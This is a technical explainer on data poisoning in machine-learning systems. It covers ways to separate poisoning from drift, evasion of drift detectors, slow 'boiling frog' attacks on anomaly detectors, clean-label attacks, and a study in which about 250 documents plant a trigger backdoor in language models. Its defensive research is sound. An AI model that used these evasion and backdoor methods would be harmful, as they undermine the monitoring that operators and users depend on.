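Reading examples works best after this breakdown. If a share r of the examples is poisoned, a random sample of n contains at least one poisoned example with probability 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ. A sample of 100 messages has a 95% chance of including a poisoned one at a poisoning rate of 3%, but only about a 10% chance at 0.1%. Almost all of the 300 messages from the new accounts would be poisoned, so reading a few would be enough to find one. The reader still has to recognise the poison, which is hard when its labels are correct.

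### Training with and without the suspect data

A more direct check is to test whether training on a suspect email causes more mistakes. Nelson and colleagues used this test on the word-stuffed emails and called it "reject on negative impact". For each suspect email, they drew 20 training messages and 50 test messages from the existing pool. They trained on the 20 messages with and without the suspect email, measured the change in mistakes on the test messages, and averaged it over five random draws.

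Every kind of word-stuffed email made the filter stop accepting, on average, at least 6.8 of the roughly 25 legitimate messages in each test set. None of 120 ordinary spam messages made it stop accepting more than 4.4, so a simple cut-off could separate the two groups. Nelson and colleagues described the experiment as small and preliminary.

The test is sensitive because the training sets are tiny. One email is about 5% of a set of 21, whereas adding one to a set of 10,000 would usually have no measurable effect. Each run also takes little computation because the sets are so small, but testing a batch of 10,000 emails would still require at least 50,000 runs. That may be practical for a filter that counts words but not for a large neural network.

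For a large model, the defender can test groups of examples instead of single ones. The defender trains one model on trusted data alone, another on trusted data plus the quarantined batch, and others on the batch with one suspicious source left out. This can also reveal poison that does harm only when there are many poisoned examples, which a test of single examples would miss. Because training involves randomness, the defender should repeat each run on the same data to see how much the results vary.

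The result depends heavily on the test set. If the test set comes from the same poisoned week, a model that has learned the false labels may score better than a clean one. If it is too old, a model that has correctly adapted to this month's mail may score worse. The test set also has to include whatever the attacker is targeting, which is why the test failed on the emails aimed at rival bids. A company could add old bids to the test set to catch that attack, but only if it anticipated the threat.

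### Telling drift, faults and poisoning apart

Benign drift, pipeline faults and poisoning tend to leave different signs, though each has exceptions.

| | Benign drift | Pipeline fault | Poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Often gradual, sometimes sudden | Usually sudden, at a software or supplier change | Sudden if the attacker is in a hurry, slow if not |
| Where it appears | Across many unrelated sources | In every record that went through the faulty step | Often in a few accounts, sites or labellers |
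| What a reader finds | Genuine examples, correctly labelled | Wrong units, blanks, duplicates, swapped fields | False labels or planted content, or nothing visibly wrong |
| Effect of training on it | Usually helps with new data | Harm that disappears once the fault is fixed | General harm, or harm only on chosen inputs |

*AI Data Security*, which the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued in May 2025 with the National Security Agency, the FBI and foreign partners, offers a simpler rule. The agencies write that slow, gradual changes are more likely to be drift, while abrupt, dramatic changes are more likely to mean that someone is trying to compromise the model, because attackers often want quick and significant effects (full text also published by the Australian Cyber Security Centre, 2025).

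That is a reasonable guide to which alarms to investigate first, but some of the agencies' own examples of drift can be sudden. One is a harmless mistake in which a data field switches from miles to kilometres, which would multiply every distance by 1.6 overnight. A company merger can also change who accesses which data in a single day.

In a study that the guidance cites, Kore and colleagues examined 239,235 chest X-rays from a Canadian hospital group, taken before and after COVID-19 arrived in March 2020. An MMD test on the images and the model's outputs detected the change, with a delay, but the usual summary of the model's accuracy barely changed. The cause was sudden but was not an attack, and a hospital that monitored only accuracy would have missed it.

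The chance that a sudden shift is an attack also depends on how often each cause occurs. If a provider has 40 sudden shifts with ordinary causes and two sudden attacks over five years, only one sudden shift in 21 is an attack. Treating gradual shifts as drift is riskier than treating sudden ones as attacks, because a patient attacker can produce a gradual shift on purpose.

Nwokoye, El-Khatib and Yang (2026), in *Online AutoML*, tested whether drift alarms coincide with poisoning. They fed network traffic from internet-connected devices to five models that learn continuously, and monitored each model's errors with a standard drift detector. For one model, the detector raised 13 alarms on clean data and 13 when the researchers had falsified 40% of the labels. In both runs, that model's scores match those of a model that gives every sample the most common label, which would explain why an error-based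 detector did not distinguish the two runs.

After the researchers added noise to 40% of the samples, another model set off 24 alarms, but only one coincided with an altered sample. About ten would have done so by chance, so the low count reflects how the study matched alarms to samples more than it reflects poisoning. Nwokoye and colleagues conclude that drift does not conclusively prove an attack. Their first result also shows that a lack of extra alarms does not prove the data is clean.

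### Separating drift from backdoors in malware data

This problem comes up constantly in malware classification, because new programs and new malware both look unlike the training data. *Backdoor Attacks During Retraining of Machine Learning Models* (Yudin, Reddy and colleagues, 2024) tried to separate genuinely new samples from ones that carry a backdoor trigger. It assumed the worst case, in which the classifier has already learned the backdoor.

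Their method relies on the trigger being fragile. If a malicious file passes as harmless only because of its trigger, damaging the trigger should flip the classifier's decision. The score of a file that is merely unfamiliar should change less. For each sample, they replaced some of the most influential features with values from randomly chosen malware, repeated this 100 times, and measured the average change in the classifier's malware score. They then increased the number of replaced features.

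In the main experiment, the classifier examined network traffic, and 5% of its harmless training samples contained the trigger. Yudin and colleagues left all Gmail traffic out of training to act as drift. With 100 features replaced, the malware score changed by about 225% for poisoned samples, 150% for Gmail and 25% to 75% for familiar traffic. When they left out traffic from the banking malware Tinba, poisoned samples still stood out, but the new Tinba samples looked no different from familiar ones.

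These are averages over 50 samples, and individual samples overlap. The best cut-off for flagging poison was between 140% and 160%, about where the average Gmail sample fell, so a filter set there could reject a lot of legitimate new traffic. Earlier tools still did worse. DUBIOUS, a detector built only to find poisoned samples, made errors on 32% of the ordinary test traffic and 72% when the test included the unfamiliar Gmail traffic. In tests on Android apps, poisoned samples also changed most, followed by drifting ones.

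The method needs a model that has learned the backdoor, so a defender who has quarantined a batch and kept a clean model would have to train a separate model on the suspect data and test that one. The method also targets malicious samples that carry the trigger. The samples that plant the backdoor are harmless with or without the trigger, so it is less clear that damaging the trigger would expose them.

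### Attacks on the drift detector

An attacker may also try to evade the monitoring. *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2024) shows that common detectors miss changes over time in certain data streams. For example, a chart of weekly averages stays flat if a rise every Monday cancels out a fall every Friday.

In *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026) attacked a malware classifier and its drift detector together, using one collection of Windows files and one of Android apps. The detector ranks a month's new files by how unusual they are, and an analyst inspects the top 500 out of 6,212 Windows files or 4,103 Android apps. An attack succeeds only if the classifier classifies the malware as harmless and the detector ranks it below the top 500. The attacker knows 10% of the original training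 data and practises on substitute models.

The defender also retrains on the most unusual files, which an attacker can exploit. The researchers added a trigger to harmless files, kept their correct labels, and put the most unusual of these files into the training set. An analyst who checked only the labels would have found nothing wrong.

The attacks worked very well against the classifier alone. With 100 poisoned Windows files, less than half a percent of the training set, the classifier labeled between 87% and 100% of malware carrying the trigger as harmless, depending on the substitute model. The poison contributed little to this, because the same alterations fooled an unpoisoned classifier at least 95% of the time. It made more difference on Android when the attacker could change only 50 features. In that case, 4,000 poisoned apps raised the success rate from about 72% to 87%.

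The drift detectors were harder to evade. One of them, CADE, uses an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each file into a short list of numbers from which it can reconstruct the original. CADE flags a file as drifting if it lies unusually far from the centre of every known class. Larger alterations made the classifier more likely to label malware as harmless, but they could also make CADE more likely to flag it, so the rate of evading both sometimes fell.

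More poison could backfire in the same way. The autoencoder has to keep the poisoned files distinct to reconstruct them. When it runs out of room near the centre of the harmless class, it moves files with the trigger further out. In one Windows test with a small autoencoder, raising the number of poisoned files from 100 to 1,000 doubled the average distance of triggered malware from that centre, from 1.15 to 2.33. With a larger autoencoder the distance hardly changed, so a defender cannot rely on this effect.

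Yang and colleagues also tested Transcendent, a detector that measures how far a file lies from the boundary between harmless and malicious. On the Windows files, Transcendent was much easier to evade when it used the classifier's internal features than when it used a separate autoencoder. An alteration that moves malware to the harmless side of the classifier also makes the malware look normal to a detector that relies on the same features. Defenders therefore have good reason to monitor data using features that the classifier does not share.

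## Slow poisoning that moves the baseline

An attacker who cannot get past a detector may still change what the detector treats as normal. Many systems compare each new batch with recent data, accept it if the difference is small, and then use it as reference data for the next comparison. Any poison in an accepted batch makes slightly more poison look normal in the next batch.

Suppose the email provider compares each week's spam share with the previous week's and investigates any change of more than two percentage points. An attacker who adds enough messages marked "spam" to raise the share from 20% to 30% in one week will trigger an investigation. An attacker who raises it by one point a week will reach 30% in ten weeks without triggering one, because in the tenth week the provider compares 30% with 29%. By then an eighth of the batch is poison, the same fraction as in the sudden attack.

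Retraining creates a similar loop inside a model. If an anomaly detector, a model that flags unusual data, trains each week on the data it accepted the week before, poison in that data makes it accept more unusual data. The attacker can then use stronger poison in the next round.

### The Boiling Frog experiments

The best-known demonstration of slow poisoning involves a detector that looks for unusual network traffic to catch denial-of-service attacks, which flood a target with traffic. *ANTIDOTE* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) used recordings from Abilene, the 12-site backbone of the research network Internet2.

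The detector measures the traffic on 54 links every five minutes and uses principal component analysis (PCA) to find the four patterns across those links that explain most of the variation in a week. It treats these patterns as normal, subtracts the part of the traffic they explain from each later measurement, and raises an alarm if the remainder is too large. Earlier users of the method retrained it regularly, for example every week. The researchers assumed that each retraining used the previous week's traffic minus anything the detector had flagged.

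An attacker can exploit the reliance on variation by sending useless traffic, called chaff, along the route of the planned attack. In the version the researchers used most, the attacker watches one link and adds more chaff when its traffic is already high. Traffic along the route then varies so much that PCA treats the variation as a normal pattern. When the real flood comes, much of it fits that pattern, and the remainder may be too small to cause an alarm.

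With clean training data, the detector missed 3.67% of attacks. After a single week of chaff that raised average traffic on the affected links by 10%, it missed 28%. It missed half when the chaff raised traffic by roughly 18%.

The researchers also tested a slower attack, called Boiling Frog, in which the attacker raised traffic on the links by a fixed percentage every week. After three weeks, the detector missed 50% of attacks when traffic grew by 5% a week and more than 70% when it grew by 15% a week. Growth of 1% or 2% a week also worked, but took longer.

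At growth rates of 1%, 2% and 5%, the detector rejected only about 5% of the chaff each week. At 15%, it rejected a larger share at first, but after a month the rejection rate had fallen to the level of the slower attacks, because training on the chaff it had accepted made the detector accept more.

Rubinstein and colleagues say the slow attack needs far less chaff. That is true of each weekly step, but three weeks of 5% growth compound to about 16%, not much below the 18% needed in a single week. The attacker's main advantage is that each week looks much like the one before. A defender who compared the third week with traffic from before the attack would see almost the whole increase.

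The multi-week results come from simulated traffic. The researchers had six months of real recordings, but the traffic changed so much that the PCA detector did not work consistently from week to week, even without an attacker. They therefore fitted daily and weekly cycles to one real week, added random noise and occasional anomalies, and generated further weeks with the same overall pattern. They acknowledge that such stationary data are unrealistic, but argue that they should have been easy for the detector to handle. The experiment shows that the detector is vulnerable, but the three-week figures are less certain for a real network, where ordinary changes in traffic could hide the poison or undo its effect.

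### How far an attacker can move the centre

Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, worked out how much poison an attacker needs against a simpler detector. A centroid detector calculates the average, c, of its n training points and flags any new point x that lies too far away:

‖x − c‖ > r.

The detector accepts everything inside a ball of radius r around the centre. The attacker wants it to accept a particular point A outside the ball, such as a malicious web request. The detector must also accept each poisoned point, so the attacker's best choice is to place each one at the edge of the ball, in the direction of A. Let D be the distance the centre has moved towards A, measured in radii. If A starts three radii from the centre, D has to reach 2 before the detector accepts A.

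The calculation first assumes a very powerful attacker, who supplies every new point and knows the detector and its training data exactly. The attacker can add points but cannot alter existing ones. If the detector keeps a fixed window of n points, each new point replaces an old one. When the replaced point is an average one, every poisoned point moves the centre by r/n. After i poisoned points,

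D = i/n,

so the attacker needs nD points. Discarding a random old point gives the same result on average.

If the detector keeps all its data, each new point has less influence than the last, because the average covers more points. The steps shrink in proportion to 1/n, 1/(n + 1), 1/(n + 2) and so on. Adding them up gives

D ≤ ln(1 + i/n), which means i ≥ n(exp(D) − 1).

This table shows the approximate number of poisoned points needed when n is 1,000.

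| Movement needed, in radii | Fixed window | All data kept |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 200 | 221 |
| 0.5 | 500 | 649 |
| 2 | 2,000 | 6,389 |
| 5 | 5,000 | 147,413 |

If the detector keeps all its data, an attacker needs an extremely large amount of poison to move the ball far, but the detector also adapts more and more slowly to legitimate changes. Keeping all the data does little to prevent small movements, which may be all an attacker needs. Kloft and Laskov tested 20 kinds of attack on web servers, and all lay less than 0.2 radii outside the ball. For those attacks, keeping all the data would have increased the required poison by less than 10%.

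The centre still moved at a steady rate when they replaced the old point most similar to the new one, even though this keeps the training data more varied and might be expected to slow the attacker. In tests with 250 real web requests as training data, an attacker had to overwrite at most 35% of them.

### What a limited share of the data can achieve

Few attackers supply all of a system's data, and the result changes completely when they supply only a share v. Clean points then pull the centre back. Once it has moved D radii, each clean point returns it by D/n radii on average, while each poisoned point still pushes it forward by 1/n. The two effects balance when

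v = (1 − v)D, or D = v/(1 − v).

An attacker who supplies 10% of the data can therefore move the centre by only 0.11 radii on average, however long the attack lasts. To move it by 2 radii, the attacker would have to supply two thirds of the data.

Patience doesn't help much here. The full formula for the average movement after i new points, clean and poisoned together, is

D = [1 − (1 − (1 − v)/n)ⁱ] × v/(1 − v).

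With a window of 1,000 and a 10% share, the centre moves half of its maximum distance after about 770 points. Further poison moves it less and less.

The limit depends on clean points being independent of one another, lying within the original ball and keeping the same average throughout. It also depends on poisoned points arriving at random among them, so an attacker who supplies 10% of the data overall but floods the system for an hour could exceed the limit for a while. If the clean data themselves drift towards A, the average they pull the centre back to moves as well.

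The simplest version also assumes that the detector goes on accepting every clean point after the centre has moved. In reality, some clean points would fall outside the displaced ball. The detector would then discard them, and the attacker's share of the accepted data would grow. Kloft and Laskov deal with this by adding a safeguard. If the detector flags more than a share α of clean points, it stops learning and returns to a safe earlier state. The average movement is then at most

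(v + α(1 − v)) / ((1 − v)(1 − α)).

With v at 10% and α at 0.5%, this is 0.117 radii, barely more than before. To apply the safeguard, the defender has to delay training on new data long enough to estimate the false positive rate. The researchers suggest 24 hours as an example. An attacker might trigger the safeguard on purpose, as with any alarm that halts retraining.

According to the formula, each of the 20 web attacks required the attacker to supply between 5.5% and 15.2% of the traffic. The researchers simulated one of them, for which the formula gave 15.2%. The attack failed when the attacker supplied 14% of the traffic and succeeded at 16%. The simulation closely matched the formula, but the data came from a single site and included only 2,950 normal requests. Supplying 5% of the traffic to a popular website would take a large number of requests, but on a quiet one it might take only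 a few an hour.

### Fixed and moving references

The choice of reference has a similar effect on the monitoring methods in the previous section. Suppose the provider runs CUSUM with the settings used there (an allowance k of 0.5 and an alarm limit h of 5), and an attacker moves a measurement by 0.05 standard deviations per batch. Suppose also that there is no noise and that the measurement was steady before the attack.

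With a fixed reference, the deviation is 0.05 in the first batch, 0.10 in the second and 0.50 in the tenth. The sum stays at zero until the eleventh batch, when the deviation first exceeds the allowance. It then grows faster with each batch and passes 5 at batch 24, when the measurement is 1.2 standard deviations from where it started.

If the defender compares each batch with the previous one, the deviation is always 0.05 standard deviations. This is below the allowance, so the sum stays at zero. After 100 batches, the measurement has moved by five standard deviations without triggering an alarm.

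A longer rolling reference only partly solves the problem. An average of the last ten batches lags 5.5 batches behind the newest one, so the deviation levels off at 0.275, still below the allowance.

| Reference | Deviation at batch 24 | First alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 1.2 | Batch 24 |
| Average of previous 20 batches | 0.525 | Batch 218 |
| Average of previous 10 batches | 0.275 | Never |
| Previous batch | 0.05 | Never |

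In the email example, a drift of 0.05 standard deviations a week means the attacker raises the number of poisoned messages per 10,000 by six or seven each week. By week 24 the attacker would be sending about 160 a week. A defender using a fixed reference would have noticed by then, but the filter would already have trained on 23 poisoned batches.

An attacker who knows the settings could also stop before the alarm goes off. If the measurement stayed half a standard deviation high, random variation would push the sum over the limit after about 38 batches, as in the earlier control-chart table, but a smaller shift could go undetected for much longer. A fixed reference therefore limits how far an attacker can move the measurement in total, but the defender may still miss small movements.

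### Attacks on industrial detectors

Slow poisoning does not always work as well as it did against the PCA detector. In *Can't Boil This Frog*, Kravchik and Shabtai (2020) tested it on a detector for a small water-treatment plant built for security research in Singapore. The detector used an autoencoder to compress and reconstruct the sensor readings, and raised an alarm when the reconstruction differed too much from the original.

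For example, an attacker who controls a water-level sensor may want to report a low level while the tank is full, so that the plant keeps pumping until the tank overflows. To prepare, the attacker falsifies the readings a little at a time, keeping each change below the alarm threshold because the system retrains only on readings that cause no alarm. The researchers assumed that the attacker knew everything about the detector, including when it would retrain.

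The researchers tried to hide ten recorded attacks. Most pushed the sensor readings far outside their normal range, and the researchers could not hide any at full strength. After they weakened the attacks, four got through. One of the four needed no poison, because the detector already missed the weakened version. Adding two related sensors to the model stopped the other three, and halving the alarm threshold stopped the one that needed no poison.

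Kravchik and Shabtai attribute the detector's resistance partly to physics. Water levels, flows and pump settings have to agree with one another, so a model trained on all of them can hardly learn to treat a false water level as normal without also making errors on normal readings. They also suggest that their small network had too few adjustable parameters to learn the false level as a separate exception.

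Kravchik's next study, *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai, 2021), was much less reassuring. It simulated seven attacks based on recordings from the same plant. The detector monitored three or four related signals, and the attacker could falsify only one. A simple method that moved the readings step by step from normal towards the attack hid all seven attacks when the detector examined two readings at a time, and six when it examined 30.

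Longer sequences forced the attacker to use more poisoned samples. One attack, which reported a dangerously low level, needed one poisoned sample with sequences of two readings and 32 with sequences of 30. Lowering the alarm threshold also helped. The researchers could reduce it from 0.2 to 0.05 without causing false alarms on the plant's data, and at least one of the attacks became impossible below a certain threshold.

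The two studies differed in several ways, including how the researchers simulated the attacks and scaled the data, so it is hard to say which change made poisoning easier. Still, the later results show that autoencoders and detectors with several sensors are not always safe from slow poisoning. In tests with artificial signals, Kravchik and colleagues found that an attacker with unlimited time could make the detector accept almost any attack. They considered this impractical, because natural drift would eventually make the poison ineffective and a human operator might notice.

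### Limiting slow poisoning when the data also drift

Natural drift may hinder an attacker, but it is also the defender's main obstacle. In the CUSUM example, a harmless trend of 0.05 standard deviations per batch would trigger an alarm at batch 24, just as the attack did, so the chart can't be used to distinguish the two.

Fixed references also go out of date. Kravchik and colleagues describe earlier work in which a detector was trained on one set of recordings from a plant. Drift made it useless on a later set from the same plant until the researchers retrained it.

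But a defender can keep a fixed reference without freezing the model. The email provider can retrain its filter every week to keep up with new kinds of spam, and also compare each week's data with a reference that its staff checked in January. If the comparison raises an alarm in June, the staff investigate the data and approve a new reference if they find no poison. For an anomaly detector like the one on Abilene, the model is the description of normal data, so the defender has to store an older version for comparison.

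The provider can turn this into a limit on cumulative change. It might allow automatic retraining until a measurement has moved one standard deviation from the last approved reference, and then require a review. At 0.05 standard deviations a week, the review would come after 20 weeks. If the staff simply reset the reference at each review, an attacker can move the data by another standard deviation each time. They need to check which sources and labels caused the movement, as they would after a sudden shift.

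Testing each retrained model on a fixed set of old attacks also helps. Rubinstein and colleagues measured their detector's failures by inserting artificial floods into the traffic, and an operator could do the same every week. A rise in missed attacks from 3.67% to 50% would be obvious even if the traffic looked normal. Legitimate changes in the traffic can also make a detector worse, so a poor result would still need investigation. The test is also reassuring only about the kinds of attack it includes.

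Limits on each source's contribution do not require a trusted baseline. If no account can supply more than 0.1% of the training data, an attacker needs at least 100 accounts to reach the 10% share in the centroid example. However, such a limit can also discard useful data from honest people who contribute a lot.

#### Robust estimators

A robust estimator is a statistic that a small share of bad data cannot change much. The mean is not robust, because one sufficiently extreme value can move it any distance. The median is robust as long as less than half of the data is bad.

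ANTIDOTE, the defence that Rubinstein and colleagues built, applies this idea to PCA. Ordinary PCA looks for the directions with the largest standard deviation, which is why a few bursts of chaff can mislead it. ANTIDOTE instead uses the median absolute deviation (MAD):

MAD = 1.486 × the median of |r − the median of all r|,

where r stands for the individual measurements. The constant makes the MAD equal to the standard deviation for normally distributed data. For the values 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12, the standard deviation is 1.6 and the MAD is 1.5. If an attacker changes the 12 to 30, the standard deviation jumps to 9.2 but the MAD stays at 1.5.

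ANTIDOTE also sets its alarm threshold differently. The original detector's threshold was based on a normal distribution for the traffic left over after subtracting the usual patterns. The real leftover traffic had more extreme values, so ANTIDOTE uses a Laplace distribution, which allows for them, and fits it with the median and the MAD.

In one illustration, heavy poisoning pulled the main direction found by PCA sharply towards the attacker's route, while ANTIDOTE's direction moved much less. Rubinstein and colleagues report that ANTIDOTE rejected more of the poisoned training data and reduced attackers' success on nearly every route through the network. The improvement was greatest under heavy poisoning. Without poisoning, ANTIDOTE made about as many errors as ordinary PCA. *Integrity Attack Case Study* (Joseph, Nelson and colleagues, 2019), a later book chapter by members of the same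 team, adds that ANTIDOTE also had a much lower false positive rate than PCA when both were poisoned.

Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues had found in *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (2008) that a simpler change, letting PCA use more patterns, did not help.

Robust estimators such as the median suit drifting data because the defender can recalculate them every week instead of relying on an old reference. But they mainly protect against extreme values, which a patient attacker can avoid. Suppose the clean data are normally distributed and 10% of a batch is poison that lies one standard deviation above the clean mean. The poison moves the batch's mean by 0.10 standard deviations and its median by 0.14, so the median is slightly worse. If the same poison lay ten standard deviations above the clean mean, it would move the batch's mean by one standard deviation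 and the median still by only 0.14.

Robust methods can also treat new but genuine data as outliers. If 5% of the provider's users start receiving mail in a language that is rare in the filter's training data, a robust method may give those messages little weight until they become more common. In the meantime, the filter would misclassify mail from people who write in that language.

### Poison that stays within ordinary error

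Even a detector with a clean, fixed reference can fail if the poison looks enough like ordinary error. Hu, Sun and Zheng studied this problem in *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning* (June 2026), using world models, which predict how an environment will respond to an agent's actions. A robot can use one to plan its movements by comparing the predicted results of different actions.

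The researchers started with a model trained on a million clean examples and updated it with 5,000 new ones, of which the attacker could alter 10%. Each example recorded a situation, an action and what happened next. The attacker changed only the recorded outcome. To stay hidden, the attacker favoured changes about as large as the clean model's usual prediction errors, and a setting controlled how strong this preference was.

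As a defence, the researchers used CUSUM to add up the differences between the clean model's predictions and the recorded outcomes. They measured its performance by the AUC, the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen poisoned sequence higher than a clean one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

On a task in which a robot arm pushes an object, CUSUM had an AUC of 0.864 when the attack gave little weight to staying hidden. It caught 40% of poisoned sequences and falsely flagged 6% of clean ones. When the attack gave staying hidden a high weight, the AUC fell to 0.509 and CUSUM caught 8% of poisoned sequences. On a task in which a simulated human figure walks, CUSUM caught 10% of the hidden poison and falsely flagged 10% of clean sequences.

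The hidden attacks did less damage, but they still cut the robot arm's average score by 8% and the walking figure's by 11%. The largest drop among the animal and human figures was 25%, for a simulated running dog. On the walking task, a defence that discarded the examples with the largest prediction errors made the damage worse. Hu and colleagues suspect that it removed clean examples and kept the poisoned ones.

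This attack is hidden because its changes are small, not because the attacker spreads them over many rounds. The reference was already clean and fixed, so a better choice between fixed and moving references would not have helped. CUSUM can add up small deviations only if poisoned data deviate more than clean data on the quantity it measures, and here they hardly did.

The main experiments assume that the attacker knows the model's design, its starting parameters and how its owner will update it. Collecting more clean examples for the update weakened the attack but did not stop it. The poisoned models were easier to spot than the poisoned data. On the pushing task, the updated model's prediction errors in use were about twice those of the clean model. An operator who tracked these errors could have noticed a problem, though possibly only after the robot had started to make mistakes.

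## Targeted and clean-label poisoning that barely changes the overall distribution

Slow poisoning works by moving the baseline, but many targeted attacks don't need to, because they hardly change the data. The poisoned examples may be too rare to noticeably change any average. Each one may look ordinary and have a correct label, so reading it doesn't reveal the attack. The attacker may also change how features combine without changing how often each one appears, which defeats any test that examines one feature at a time. An attack can combine these methods.

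### Correctly labelled examples that mislead a model

The spammer with the watches poisoned a word-counting filter with harmless messages that contained the right words. A similar trick works on neural networks. A network turns each image into an internal numerical description, and its last layer divides the space of descriptions into classes. Two images that look different to a person can have almost the same description.

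In a feature collision attack, the attacker might want a classifier to label one particular photo of a fish as a dog. The attacker takes a photo of a dog and alters it slightly, so that the network's internal representation of it is close to that of the fish. A person still sees a dog and labels it "dog". When the network trains on the altered photo, it learns to place it on the dog side of the decision boundary, and the nearby fish tends to end up on the same side.

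Shafahi, Huang and colleagues introduced the method in *Poison Frogs* (2018). One altered image could be enough when the victim retrained only the last layer of an existing network. When the victim retrained the whole network, its internal descriptions of images changed too, and the attack needed about 50 altered images.

Gradient matching, from *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020), was designed for networks trained from scratch. Each training step uses a gradient, which gives the direction to adjust the network's parameters so that it fits the current examples better. The attacker alters a set of correctly labelled images so that together they push the parameters in nearly the same direction as a fish mislabelled "dog" would. The network then learns to classify the fish as a dog without training on the fish.

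Both methods depend on the attacker predicting how the victim will train. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (2021), Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues compared several attacks under the same conditions and found that success depended heavily on the test set-up. Attacks that had looked strong in their original experiments often did much worse under more realistic conditions. Even so, a defender can't count on the attacker predicting the training incorrectly.

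One altered photo among 50,000 is a poisoning rate of only 0.002%, which leaves almost no change for a distribution test to detect. The best clue is probably that the photo is labelled "dog" but its features are close to those of fish photos. A check on individual examples can look for such mismatches, provided the defender's network represents images in much the same way as the network the attacker used to craft the photo.

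### Changing how features occur together

In the earlier invoice example, attackers linked invoices with spam without changing the overall share of either. *Associative Poisoning to Generative Machine Learning* (Mohus, Li and Yang, 2025) develops this idea into an attack on image generators, which learn to produce new images that resemble their training data. The attack aims to make two features appear together either more often or less often in the generated images.

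Two yes-or-no features divide the images into four groups. The attacker increases the shares of images with both features and with neither by δ each, and decreases the shares of the two groups with only one feature by δ each. The total share of images with each feature stays the same. One worked example uses CelebA, a collection of celebrity photos with labels such as "high cheekbones" and "male". This table shows the largest change the attacker could make in that example, where δ is 29 percentage points.

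| Group | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| High cheekbones and male | 13% | 42% |
| High cheekbones, not male | 32% | 3% |
| Male, without high cheekbones | 29% | 0% |
| Neither | 26% | 55% |
| Total with high cheekbones | 45% | 45% |
| Total male | 42% | 42% |

The correlation between two such features runs from −1 to 1, and it is 0 when they are unrelated. If the features have shares p and q, the attack changes it by

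δ / √(p(1 − p)q(1 − q)).

In this example the change is about 1.18, which takes the correlation from −0.24 to 0.94.

Mohus and colleagues trained ten clean and ten poisoned generators for each setting and used classifiers to label the generated images. Poisoning raised the correlation between high cheekbones and being male from −0.14 to 0.44 with one generator, Diffusion-GAN, but only from −0.06 to 0.16 with another, DDPM-IP. The share of images with each feature did not differ significantly between clean and poisoned generators. Attacks on continuous features worked less well. Of six attempts to strengthen or weaken the link between average colours, only one produced a significant change in Diffusion-GAN's images.

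The attack's stealth has limits. Mohus and colleagues' own significance tests show that Diffusion-GAN scored slightly worse after poisoning with both pairs of CelebA features, although they describe the quality of the generated images as unaffected. The attack also takes a lot of poison, since the change in the table means replacing 58% of the photos. When the attacker controlled only part of the dataset, the effect on the generated images became statistically significant once that part exceeded about 10%.

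If an attacker replaces 10% of the images, a test of the right combination of features would easily detect the change. The share of images with both features rises by five percentage points, which is at least ten standard errors in a batch of 10,000.

Mohus and colleagues think a victim is unlikely to know how often each pair of features normally occurs, because the number of combinations grows so quickly. This seems too pessimistic for labelled features, since 200 of them form only 19,900 pairs, which a computer can count easily. A Bonferroni correction raises the threshold from about 3.7 standard errors when testing the 200 features individually to about 4.7 when testing every pair. Combinations of three features are harder, since there are 1.3 million of them. A bigger problem is that an attacker can pick a feature nobody has labelled, such as background colour.

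One proposed method is to measure the association between every pair of labelled features, flag the most extreme pairs and resample the data until those pairs are unrelated. But many strong associations are genuine, and removing them would make the data less accurate. Resampling for several pairs could also discard much of the dataset. Comparing each pair's frequency with its frequency in trusted reference data would avoid treating every strong association as suspicious.

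### The 250-document result

Poisoned examples can go unnoticed in a large language model's training data simply because they are rare. Developers first train the model on an enormous amount of text (pretraining), then on smaller, selected sets of examples that teach it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests (post-training). Earlier experiments on poisoning during pretraining assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the text, such as 0.1%. Under that assumption, an attacker would need more documents to poison a larger model, because larger models train on more text.

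Souly, Rando and colleagues tested the assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). The team, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They trained each size on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, or 260 billion tokens for the largest, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents scattered at random through the text. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on twice as much clean text. They ran every combination three times, which produced 72 models.

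The backdoor was meant to make a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Each poisoned document contained some ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then random tokens. The researchers measured the backdoor's effect by perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable. An increase of 50 after the trigger was enough to make the text noticeably worse.

Models of every size learned the backdoor from 250 poisoned documents, but none learned it from 100. With 250, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 at the end of training. Those 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. Anthropic's summary of the study shows that the two largest models began to respond to the trigger after about 100 to 125 poisoned documents, which may explain why 100 were not enough.

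Souly and colleagues also tested a trigger that makes a model switch from English to German. They continued training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from a point halfway through its original training. They varied the poisoning rate from 0.1% to 5%, but the attack's success again followed the number of poisoned examples the model had seen. Putting many of them in the same training step made each one less effective. They suggest that a model needs a certain number of separate training steps on poisoned data to learn the behaviour.

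The pattern also held for fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset. The backdoor made Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo comply with harmful requests that contained the trigger. The number of poisoned examples needed changed little when the dataset grew from 1,000 examples to 100,000. Another backdoor, which made GPT-3.5 Turbo switch to German, passed an 80% success rate with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples at every dataset size. That is 5% to 9% of the smallest dataset and 0.05% to 0.09% of the largest.

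The "near-constant" number of examples required still depends on the behaviour, the model and the training settings. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, lowering the learning rate (how far each step changes the parameters) by a factor of 16 raised the number required from 20 to 90.

#### What further training does to the backdoor

Clean training weakened the backdoors at an unpredictable rate. Pythia's German backdoor faded slowly over at least 1,700 further training steps, at a speed that depended on how the researchers had spread the poisoned data. When they put all of Llama's poisoned examples at the start of fine-tuning, training on about 100,000 clean examples afterwards brought the attack's success rate close to zero.

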